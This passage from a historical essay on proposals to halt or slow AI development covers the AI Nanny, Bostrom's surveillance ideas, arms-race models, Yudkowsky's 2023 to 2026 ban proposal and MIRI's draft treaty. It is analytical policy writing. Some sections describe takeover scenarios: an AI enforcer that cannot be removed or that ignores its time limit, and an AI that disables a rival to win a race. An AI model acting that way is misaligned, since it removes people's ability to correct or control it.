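- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- Avoid actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- Listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals.
- Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

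The AI Nanny would in effect enforce a temporary ban on self-improving AI. In the journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

Goertzel supported the idea of an AI Nanny mainly by criticizing the alternatives. He thought nobody could halt technological progress, which was letting people do more damage with less money and skill. If the United States stopped developing AI, he argued, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity. He also thought a permanent halt was undesirable. He believed regulators were too slow to enforce Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment without a Nanny's help, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good Singularity.

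The argument depends heavily on that last judgement. Goertzel had a reason for it, since keeping an AI's goals stable through unlimited self-improvement is hard, and a Nanny that barely changed itself would mostly avoid that problem. But the builders would still have to specify the right goals for a machine that was smarter than they were and controlled the world's robots. A mistake like the one Yudkowsky found in Hibbard's reward for human happiness could be just as deadly in a Nanny.

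Two of the goals could also conflict. The Nanny must suppress technologies that threaten its work, but somebody has to develop the more intelligent AI that will replace it. The Nanny would have to distinguish dangerous research from the research needed to build its successor.

Goertzel also agreed that the plan would require something like a world government. Either one group would install the Nanny without everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He acknowledged that the developers might secretly program it to obey only them, but thought an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. He added that rivals who suspected such a trick might torture the developers to get the password. Another objection was that people might notice a fatal flaw soon after starting the Nanny and be unable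 to undo it. His whole reply was "Oops." He admitted that the scheme was odious, and asked for a realistic alternative that was less odious.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin objected that Goertzel's Nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control. He proposed a worldwide surveillance state run with narrow AI, programs that perform particular tasks and lack general intelligence. He called this "AI police" and noted that China already used a more limited system against ordinary crime. Narrow programs would be less likely to take over the world, but people would have to direct them, and those people would hold the power that Goertzel had wanted to give to the Nanny.

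### Caplan on why a world tyranny might last

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, examined what people might do with such power in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had requested for their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He published highlights on the blog Econlib (2005). By the estimates he cited, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. Those regimes soon fell or became much less brutal, and Caplan asked whether that was inevitable or lucky.

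Caplan concluded that totalitarian rule had ended largely through luck. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their people starved, and reform came only after conditions had improved. The Nazis fell because they lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, the worst terror ended after a change of leader. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan thought such leaders softened their policies mainly because high officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

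A regime could protect future leaders from these doubts by cutting off contact with foreigners, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it would learn little from other countries and might fall so far behind that they could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that even a milder world government would leave the people it harmed with no other country to move to.

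Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admitted the figures were guesses, but thought explicit numbers made disagreements clearer.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
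| The number of countries does not fall during the thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

By these figures, lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely if all countries merge as if their number does not fall. An AI treaty would not necessarily raise the risk that much, since an agency that inspects computers would have much less power than a world government. But Caplan expected powerful agencies to grow. He argued that an environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' economic policy. An agency that controlled advanced computing might expand in the same way, because so many industries depend on computing.

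If a successful ban requires a world government, and lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, the figure of 25 per cent can serve as rs, the risk that remains after a ban succeeds, in the earlier formula for deciding whether a ban is worth attempting. No ban would then be worth attempting in Yudkowsky's example, where the risk without a ban is 20 per cent. If the risk were 90 per cent without a ban and 95 per cent after a failed one, the ban would need a chance of success above (0.95 − 0.90)/(0.95 − 0.25), or about 7 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if there were no danger of tyranny. Caplan's warning could therefore be decisive for someone who thinks AI is fairly safe, but would matter much less to someone who expects disaster.

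Caplan accepted that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he was suspicious of such claims, because totalitarian movements have always said that the world faces a grave danger and must make great sacrifices. He repeated on Econlib (2008) that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for a greater one. He pointed out that many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century gradually became rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. Poverty is a weak comparison for AI, though, because extinction, unlike a slow start in reducing poverty, is irreversible.

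Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than separate states do. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become. Bostrom also suggested that one country or a group of countries might use a breakthrough in AI to dominate all the others. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent the leader from keeping a monopoly for long enough. His answer assumes a soft takeoff, whereas in a hard takeoff a lead of a few weeks might be long enough.

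### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Caplan thought power should stay divided among many countries. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considered when divided power could be disastrous. He compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

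As an illustration, Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments might close physics departments, but the secret would still get out. They might then confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Many cities would be destroyed anyway, and Bostrom called this the optimistic version. Like Joy, he worried about weapons that require little more than knowledge, but he considered in more detail what it would take to stop people from using them.

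His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he called its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. Police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even those crimes that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
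2. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defined devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or as a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He thought it was an open question whether the hypothesis was true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false.

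If it is true, governments might need to watch everyone continuously. Bostrom illustrated this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the encrypted recordings in real time and send suspicious ones to "freedom officers", who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. For 7.7 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was less than 1 per cent of world output in 2019 after adjusting for price differences between countries, but slightly more at market exchange rates. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a press article that reached the Extropians' mailing list, called the proposals chilling.

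Bostrom himself had serious reservations. A despot could use such surveillance to survive a rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He discussed the option of building the system and leaving it switched off until an emergency, but warned that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since somebody might later misuse it.

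*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Bostrom's plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote. A reader objected that Bostrom had discussed the drawbacks and had said only that protection against many vulnerabilities was a considerable reason to favour surveillance and global governance. Bostrom thought the strength of this reason was roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

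The case for tagging everyone applies to AI only if a small group can build a dangerous machine with ordinary equipment. Even then, a camera worn by a programmer would mostly show typing, so the system would also have to analyse the code. While builders need large clusters of advanced chips, an authority could monitor the chip factories and data centres without monitoring most people. Bostrom recognised that narrower measures could give partial protection against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need their own machine to make it. This resembles Hibbard's idea of supplying powerful chips only to inspected computing centres.

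Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, had already applied similar reasoning to AI. They warned that developers racing to build the first superintelligence might neglect safety, and that a superintelligence might then discover cheap ways to destroy humanity. They suggested improving international institutions, but also considered favouring a path of development that would give one actor a decisive advantage. If necessary, that actor could stabilise the world by taking control of the dangerous technology or setting up a monitoring system to stop its use. Drexler had expected his "leading force" to hold a similar position, and everyone else would again depend on the dominant actor's restraint.

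### Abuse, error and permanence

Kurzweil said that only a totalitarian system could stop these technologies, and critics now call some draft AI treaties authoritarian. Such objections can refer to several dangers, which do not apply equally to a human government and an AI.

| Danger | Human world authority | AI enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse: the enforcer uses its power for selfish ends | A serious risk, since people seek wealth, status and power | A risk if its goals are selfish or its builders keep secret control |
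| Error: the enforcer means well but does harm | A serious risk, especially if officials hide bad news | A serious risk if its goals or beliefs are wrong |
| Permanence: nobody can remove or correct the enforcer | Possible if no independent countries remain | Possible as soon as nobody can overpower it |

Honest leaders are less likely to abuse their power, but they can still make errors. Caplan noted that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people under totalitarian governments are afraid to report bad news. An authority that frightened its own inspectors might therefore fail to find an illegal AI project. An AI would not fear its superiors, but if its goals were wrong, better information would only help it pursue them more effectively.

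Permanence would make the other dangers much worse, because people could never recover from a mistake or remove a tyrant. Caplan thought that life extension might stabilise a dictatorship, and that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had never aged. An AI enforcer would not age either, so it would avoid the succession problem that weakened twentieth-century dictatorships. Goertzel's 200-year limit was meant to prevent permanent rule, but it would work only if the Nanny chose to obey it. A treaty between governments can also have an expiry date, and countries that keep their own armed forces have some power to enforce it.

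The categories overlap when human rulers use AI to enforce their orders. Past dictators needed soldiers, police officers and informers, any of whom might refuse. Rulers who had Turchin's AI police could watch everyone with far fewer human helpers. They would still have selfish human motives, but would lose one of the checks on their power.

Caplan did not think better surveillance alone would make a tyranny last longer. The later Soviet leaders kept their country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat to them came from doubters inside the party. He was more worried about technologies that could detect or prevent such doubts, and about the disappearance of free countries. By his reasoning, inspectors working for many independent governments would be much less dangerous than a world state, even if the inspectors could see a great deal. But a country independent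 enough to restrain the enforcer might also be able to defy the ban.

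## Why a global ban was judged unenforceable (2006–2022)

Most writers on AI risk thought no one could enforce a ban, so they did not ask whether an enforcer would be too powerful. In 2001 Yudkowsky made unenforceability one step in his argument against a ban. Over the next two decades people came to take it for granted. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that later emerged in a lawsuit, that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

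### Unanimous, majority and local strategies

The most systematic version of the argument came from Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In the final text, which appeared in 2008 in the collection by Bostrom and Cirkovic, he sorted plans for reducing the risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if one person or a small group defects.
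- A majority strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to act in a particular way.
- A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a specific task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called strategies that require everyone's cooperation "unworkable", though people kept proposing them. He thought strategies that require only a majority sometimes succeed, but that they take decades and a good deal of luck, and that history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He usually preferred local strategies, which a small group can carry out. Raising $100 million is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

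Yudkowsky concluded that a few people could speed up a good technology on their own, but slowing down a bad one required most people to cooperate, which was difficult. Halting a technology tended to require everyone to cooperate, which was impossible. This matched the policy of selective support he had favoured in 2001, but he now left more room for law. If the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unFriendly ones, then only most AIs would have to be Friendly, not all of them. Legislators could then usefully require researchers to publish their plans for Friendliness, or penalise those whose AIs did damage.

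Yudkowsky doubted that the first AI would be so harmless, because he thought a sudden jump in intelligence was the most likely outcome. One of his reasons was an analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. If each self-improvement triggers 0.9994 more on average, a single improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, before the process dies out, but with an average of 1.0006 the process could continue indefinitely. He also imagined a race between two AIs to develop nanotechnology, in which the winner finishes six hours earlier and uses the time to disable its rival. If intelligence jumped this suddenly, one team would have to make its AI Friendly on the first attempt, but it would not need anyone else's cooperation.

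He described one situation in which only unanimity would help, where a single AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs and no AI could stop people from building more. He thought this situation was unlikely, but that humanity would be doomed if it occurred. AIs designed to stop growing at a fixed point would not change the result unless they could also restrain other AIs, as Goertzel's AI Nanny was later meant to do.

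The classification rests on an unstated assumption about who can defect. A ban needs the cooperation of everyone able to build a self-improving AI, which could mean billions of people or a few dozen governments and companies. Within a country, a majority can also coerce the rest, as it does with laws against counterfeiting. Yudkowsky wrote that whether one defector could cause a global catastrophe was no more subject to human decision than the speed of light. That may be true of what a finished AI could do, but the number of people able to build one depends partly on the price and supply of computers, which governments can influence.

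### SIAI and McGinnis on competition

SIAI repeated the verdict in a milder form four years after the draft chapter. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) mentioned Joy's call for global restrictions and replied that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". Their one-sentence argument, like Vinge's in 1993, does not explain how a violator would avoid being caught.

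They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight, and that there might be a glut of hardware by the time somebody solved it. Inspectors would then learn very little from counting computers. The same paper still recommended research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, made the case at greater length in *Accelerating AI*. He argued that if the United States alone gave up AI, rogue nations would have more incentive to develop it. He thought this would make the whole world worse off, because the United States used its power to maintain global peace. A worldwide agreement, he wrote, would face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, and Iran and North Korea showed how hard it was to make rogue nations give up weapons. An AI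 ban would also be much harder to verify, because a bomb requires substantial infrastructure, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage".

McGinnis objected to Joy's proposal that scientists take an oath. He argued that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments would not let their own scientists keep a promise that weakened national defence, and private industry would pay them well to break it. Even scientists who wanted to comply could not easily predict which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

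He wanted the American government to fund Friendly AI, whereas he read SIAI as favouring a hands-off approach. He proposed grants like those of the National Institutes of Health rather than a prize, because officials did not know enough to write requirements or even define the goal clearly. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. A successful AI could also help officials foresee the effects of other fast-moving technologies.

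The grants are a sensible answer to Yudkowsky's worry about incompetent legislators, because the panels could change their minds each year without amending a law. But McGinnis's two main claims do not fit together well. He hoped that friendly systems would keep "a head start in calculating power" and use it to find ways to prevent dangers from other AIs. If computing power gives such an advantage, a researcher in a garage is not much of a threat, and a government could hold back dangerous projects by controlling large computers. He qualified his claim about enforcement, writing that even a domestic ban would be difficult "at least at current levels of technology".

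### Before or after a Sputnik moment

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Ben Goertzel and the AI researcher Joel Pitt framed the unenforceability of a global ban as a dilemma about timing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. They defined an "AGI Sputnik moment" as an achievement that makes the public and policymakers see human-level AGI as a realistic prospect in the short to medium term. The name refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which shocked the United States into expanding its space programme.

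They argued that nobody would accept a ban before such a moment. Useful AI was already part of search engines, military logistics and Wall Street trading, and they saw no rule that would reliably separate it from early AGI. A recent workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise rigorous tests of progress without reaching a definite conclusion. They also asked how anyone would stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing government-approved statistical code with something that learned better.

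Critics of a global ban argued that it would come too late if imposed after the Sputnik moment. Some countries would press ahead because the benefits were obvious, and research would move faster than diplomacy. Other countries would struggle to detect violations, since AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, these critics expected a failed ban to leave the work to less scrupulous developers.

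This dilemma holds only if the interval between the demonstration and the finished machine is fairly short. A treaty might be possible in five years but not in five weeks. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that if severe technical problems slowed progress after the Sputnik moment, governments might have time to build a system of treaties like the one for nuclear weapons.

Goertzel and Pitt also looked for a precedent, but they knew of no advanced economy that had slowed a technology that was vaguely defined, useful in many industries and dangerous only in speculation. They acknowledged that governments had slowed nuclear power, but it was clearly defined, belonged to one industry and posed immediate dangers. One reader suggested restrictions on cryptography as the closest example in computing. The United States had long limited exports of strong encryption, but it relaxed most of those limits around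 2000, after the software had spread widely. This example supports Goertzel and Pitt more than the reader, because encryption runs on any computer and is easy to copy.

### Shulman on arms control

Carl Shulman, a co-author of SIAI's 2010 paper, treated enforceability as an open question. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), he noted that calls for regulation had usually met the reply that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes with a comparison to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He examined where the comparison did not hold.

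Shulman and Armstrong (2011) extended the analysis and found important differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and a country a few years behind could still catch up. An intelligence explosion might make a short lead decisive. If it made research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of research at the earlier pace. The leader might then be able to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. Developing such an AI could also kill everyone by accident. Every state would therefore gain more from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons.

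The agreement would also be harder to enforce. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member's territory, which Shulman and Armstrong called "incredibly intrusive". They would also have to catch a violator before it completed an intelligence explosion, because afterwards it might be strong enough to ignore the punishments that other countries can impose on a state that secretly builds a bomb.

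Shulman and Armstrong did not endorse a ban, which they thought would require strong evidence of very high risks in the near term. They were more hopeful about agreements that prevented a race, permitted careful development and shared the benefits. They also suggested that early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage, which those powers could use to enforce safety rules and slow later development. This would solve the verification problem by relying again on a dominant enforcer, but they listed permanent totalitarianism among the possible results of a national monopoly.

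Shulman later contributed to *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that models such a race mathematically and whose abstract MIRI published. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its final score is its skill minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. The model also includes the enmity e between teams. When e is 0, teams do not mind losing to a rival whose AI is safe, and when e is 1, they consider losing as bad as a catastrophe.

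Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team will cut its own safety as low as (1 − e)s in order to win, since below that it would rather lose. The leader stays ahead only if s is no more than (1 − e)s + d, so it chooses s = d/e, or full safety if d/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster changes as follows:

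| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

An agreement to share the benefits could lower e, and so might reduce the danger without stopping anyone's research. The model also shows that teams may take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, so treaty inspectors who revealed this could make a race worse unless the treaty also limited the racing. The model assumes that every team understands the danger, which governments and companies may not.

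Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites Shulman's 2009 paper for the point that private developers are less likely to remain underground as government surveillance improves. Early opponents of a ban had stressed that cheaper computers would make violations easier, but they mostly ignored this opposite trend.

### Regulation without a ban

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala, a researcher who worked with MIRI, reviewed the range of proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which MIRI first issued in 2013. They counted regulation among the promising options for the medium term. They rejected relinquishment because they thought it had many of the same problems as regulation, but worse, and they knew of no case of people permanently giving up such a general-purpose technology.

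This separates the two policies more sharply than the enforcement problem justifies. An agency that could check whether a laboratory was following safety rules could also check whether it had stopped work. Permanence is a real difference, since a permanent ban has to survive every change of government and every fall in the price of computers. But the survey's historical objection applies only to giving up a technology permanently, and a halt of ten or twenty years would not need a precedent for that.

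Bill Hibbard was no more hopeful about delay. In a 2012 dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, he called slowing the growth of AI capabilities impossible. Yet his own 2003 enforcement scheme, which relied on chip controls, would have let the government slow every project in its territory, including the government's own, if it had worked. The two positions are consistent only if the obstacle is political, meaning that governments are able to slow AI down but will not choose to, and public opinion can change that choice.

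### Grace's challenge to the assumption

Katja Grace published "Let's think about slowing down AI" in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She was the lead researcher at AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. She found it strange that people who feared a machine might destroy humanity had worked so hard to build a safe one first, yet had done so little to persuade others not to build the dangerous one. Many seemed to have dismissed the idea of persuading others before examining it.

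Grace objected to treating "slowing down" as a single extreme policy. It could mean a worldwide ban, but also a researcher choosing another topic, a funder declining a grant, or a professional body adopting a rule against certain experiments. Coordination, she argued, did not usually need a world government. Yudkowsky's objection to strategies that require everyone's cooperation does not apply to these modest measures, because each adds a little delay even if other people ignore it.

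She listed technologies that people had held back despite their value. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year worldwide. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and then worked under restrictions. Few countries pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though enhancement might make them more competitive and no treaty binds all of them. China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

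None of these examples has every feature Goertzel and Pitt asked for in a precedent. The vaccines and the cloning are easy to define, and each belongs to one field. But the examples do refute the broader claim that a valuable technology always goes ahead because somebody gains from it. The gene-editing case also shows that a restraint can survive one scientist breaking it, though this would be less reassuring if his experiment could have killed everyone.

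Grace also questioned whether countries had to race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage over the loser, but if the winner's AI is likely to kill the winner too, even a selfish government has no reason to want to finish first. Whether governments race therefore depends on how dangerous they believe the AI to be. A country that puts the danger at 1 per cent may race against one that puts it at 50 per cent, and talks between them would have to begin with the evidence for the danger.

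Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought a slowdown could backfire because computers and algorithms would keep improving during it, making it easier for a dangerous AI that came later to take over. He also thought the restrictions would tend to bind the more careful developers. The first point resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 argument about computing power, and it applies most strongly to a policy that stops companies from training AI but lets them keep accumulating chips. A policy that also limited chip production would leave a smaller stockpile.

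### How much depended on cheap computers

McGinnis was right about garages when he wrote. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. The training took five or six days, and no inspector would have noticed it. AlexNet beat every rival in the leading competition and set off the boom in neural networks.

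Ten years later, no one could have trained a leading system in a garage. Google trained its language model PaLM, announced in April 2022, on 6,144 specialised chips, using about five million times as much computation as AlexNet. Krizhevsky's machine would have needed roughly 80,000 years to do the same. Altman later said that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training that August, had cost more than $100 million, the sum Yudkowsky had used in 2008 as an example of what a local strategy might raise. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of such chips and chipmaking equipment to China, having judged the supply concentrated enough to be worth controlling, though some chips were soon smuggled past the controls.

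SIAI's expectation of a glut of hardware was therefore a poor guide to the systems that led the field. New ideas mattered, but developers got much of their progress by using far more computing power, so the leading projects were large, as Hibbard had guessed.

Their advantage over small groups would not last forever. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. The research group Epoch found that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. If both trends held for the most advanced systems, the cost of a given result would halve every ten months or so, and a result that cost $100 million would cost $1,000 after about 14 years. A ban might slow both trends by shrinking the industry behind them. But a ban that relied only on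 controlling large computers would probably have to keep tightening its limits, which would eventually reach ordinary machines.

Cheap computing was one reason a ban was judged unenforceable. Two others, the dispute over where to draw the line between ordinary and dangerous AI and the rivalry between states, would remain even if every chip were registered. The evidence for how rivalry would affect a ban came mainly from nuclear weapons and from guesses about how governments would value an AI that none of them had yet seen. No major power proposed a ban on self-improving AI during these years, so nobody knew whether the others would refuse. The rising cost of AI made large projects easier to detect but did not provide a way to stop a nuclear-armed state that had decided to build one.

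## The return of the enforced ban (2023–2026)

In March 2023 Yudkowsky, one of the earliest opponents of a ban, revived the demand for one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an article for *TIME* magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little.

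He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics chips (GPUs) used for these runs, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. Governments and armed forces would get no exemption, though he might have allowed one for AIs trained only on problems in biology. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted nuclear powers to run some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary.

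### How Yudkowsky explains his reversal

As recently as June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote in his essay "AGI Ruin" that people could not just decide against building AGI, because GPUs were everywhere and researchers kept improving and publishing the algorithms.

He gave part of his explanation in *TIME*. More than sixty years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He had also spent twenty years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously. Friends now told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the risk, they sometimes said maybe nobody should build AGI, which gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

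He said more about his politics in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay he wrote after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. As a child he read P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxes depend on a gun held to somebody's head, and drew the libertarian lesson that government is violence. He still thinks laws rest on force, but he now cares a great deal about whether people can foresee that force and avoid it. He also wrote that politicians were "a lot more sensible, in some real-life cases" than libertarian books had led him to expect. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres consulted him, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily, and they later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules.

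None of this explains why he stopped thinking a ban was impossible, but he has changed his mind about the main precedent, nuclear weapons. In 2001 he told anyone who hoped to turn the world away from computing to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test. In 2026 he cited them as grounds for hope, because the United States and the Soviet Union had slowed their spread without a world dictatorship.

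Other likely reasons have to be inferred. Yudkowsky now expects disaster if development continues, and by the break-even formula from his 2001 argument, a ban can then be worth attempting even if it will probably fail. He also thinks less of the leading developers. He once expected the most advanced projects to have the most capable and therefore the most careful people, but he now says that the founders of AI companies were "selected to be blind to difficulties". Finally, his preferred alternative had not worked. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would focus mainly on policy and public communication because it thought research on alignment, the current name for the problem of giving an AI the right goals, was very unlikely to succeed in time.

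### Why a partial ban would not be enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would kill everyone if built with anything like current methods, whatever its builders intended. Programmers create a modern model by writing a fairly short program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a situation unlike its training. Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

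If their premise is right, it does not matter where the machine is. Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, a superintelligence built there could still kill people everywhere. He said that blocking one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would save nobody and only slightly delay everyone's death. If one company closed, its researchers would move to other companies and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would sell its chips to somebody else.

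This is a good argument against measures that leave the supply of chips and researchers untouched. It is weaker against the small delays that Katja Grace recommended, since extra months could help people working on safety. Yudkowsky, however, thinks safety researchers need decades. A single country could also cause a long delay if it controlled something that every developer needed, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

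In 2006 Yudkowsky called strategies that require everyone's cooperation unworkable. The ban he later proposed must cover everyone but doesn't need everyone's agreement, because a coalition of great powers would compel the rest. This makes the ban closer to what he called a majority strategy in 2006, slow and uncertain but not hopeless.

### Airstrikes and predictable force

Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Just as people in a well-run country know that they will not be shot if they pay their taxes, a government would know that it had nothing to fear if it did not build an illegal data centre. He condemned attacks on AI companies and their leaders, partly because he expected them to fail. A murdered executive or researcher would soon be replaced, and the public would turn against the cause.

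Yudkowsky mentioned airstrikes because he thought vague threats could start wars. By one account, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness, and Saddam Hussein may have similarly misread the United States before he invaded Kuwait. Yudkowsky's hardest case is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the United States and China explain that they were terrified and would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but would accept that risk.

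Whether a strike is worthwhile depends heavily on whose data centre it is, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a strike has a one-in-ten chance of provoking an attack that kills 100 million people, so the expected loss is 10 million lives. For someone who counts only people now alive, the strike is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the data centre will lead to the deaths of all eight billion by more than 0.125 percentage points. If the data centre were Russia's and the war could kill five billion, the threshold at the same odds would be 6.25 percentage points. The attackers could also be wrong about what was in the building, as the US government was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

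One reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but denied that states can be relied on to provide it, arguing that governments which escape accountability often use force capriciously. This is a serious objection to a ban that depends on the restraint of the United States and China, but it does not make private violence any more likely to stop AI.

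### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has turned the proposal into a legal text. An earlier draft moratorium, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an online supplement to the 2025 book, in response to requests from members of Congress and others for concrete proposals, though it said it was not expert in policy. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a version of more than fifty pages, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

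The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and keep the rules up to date. The main rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
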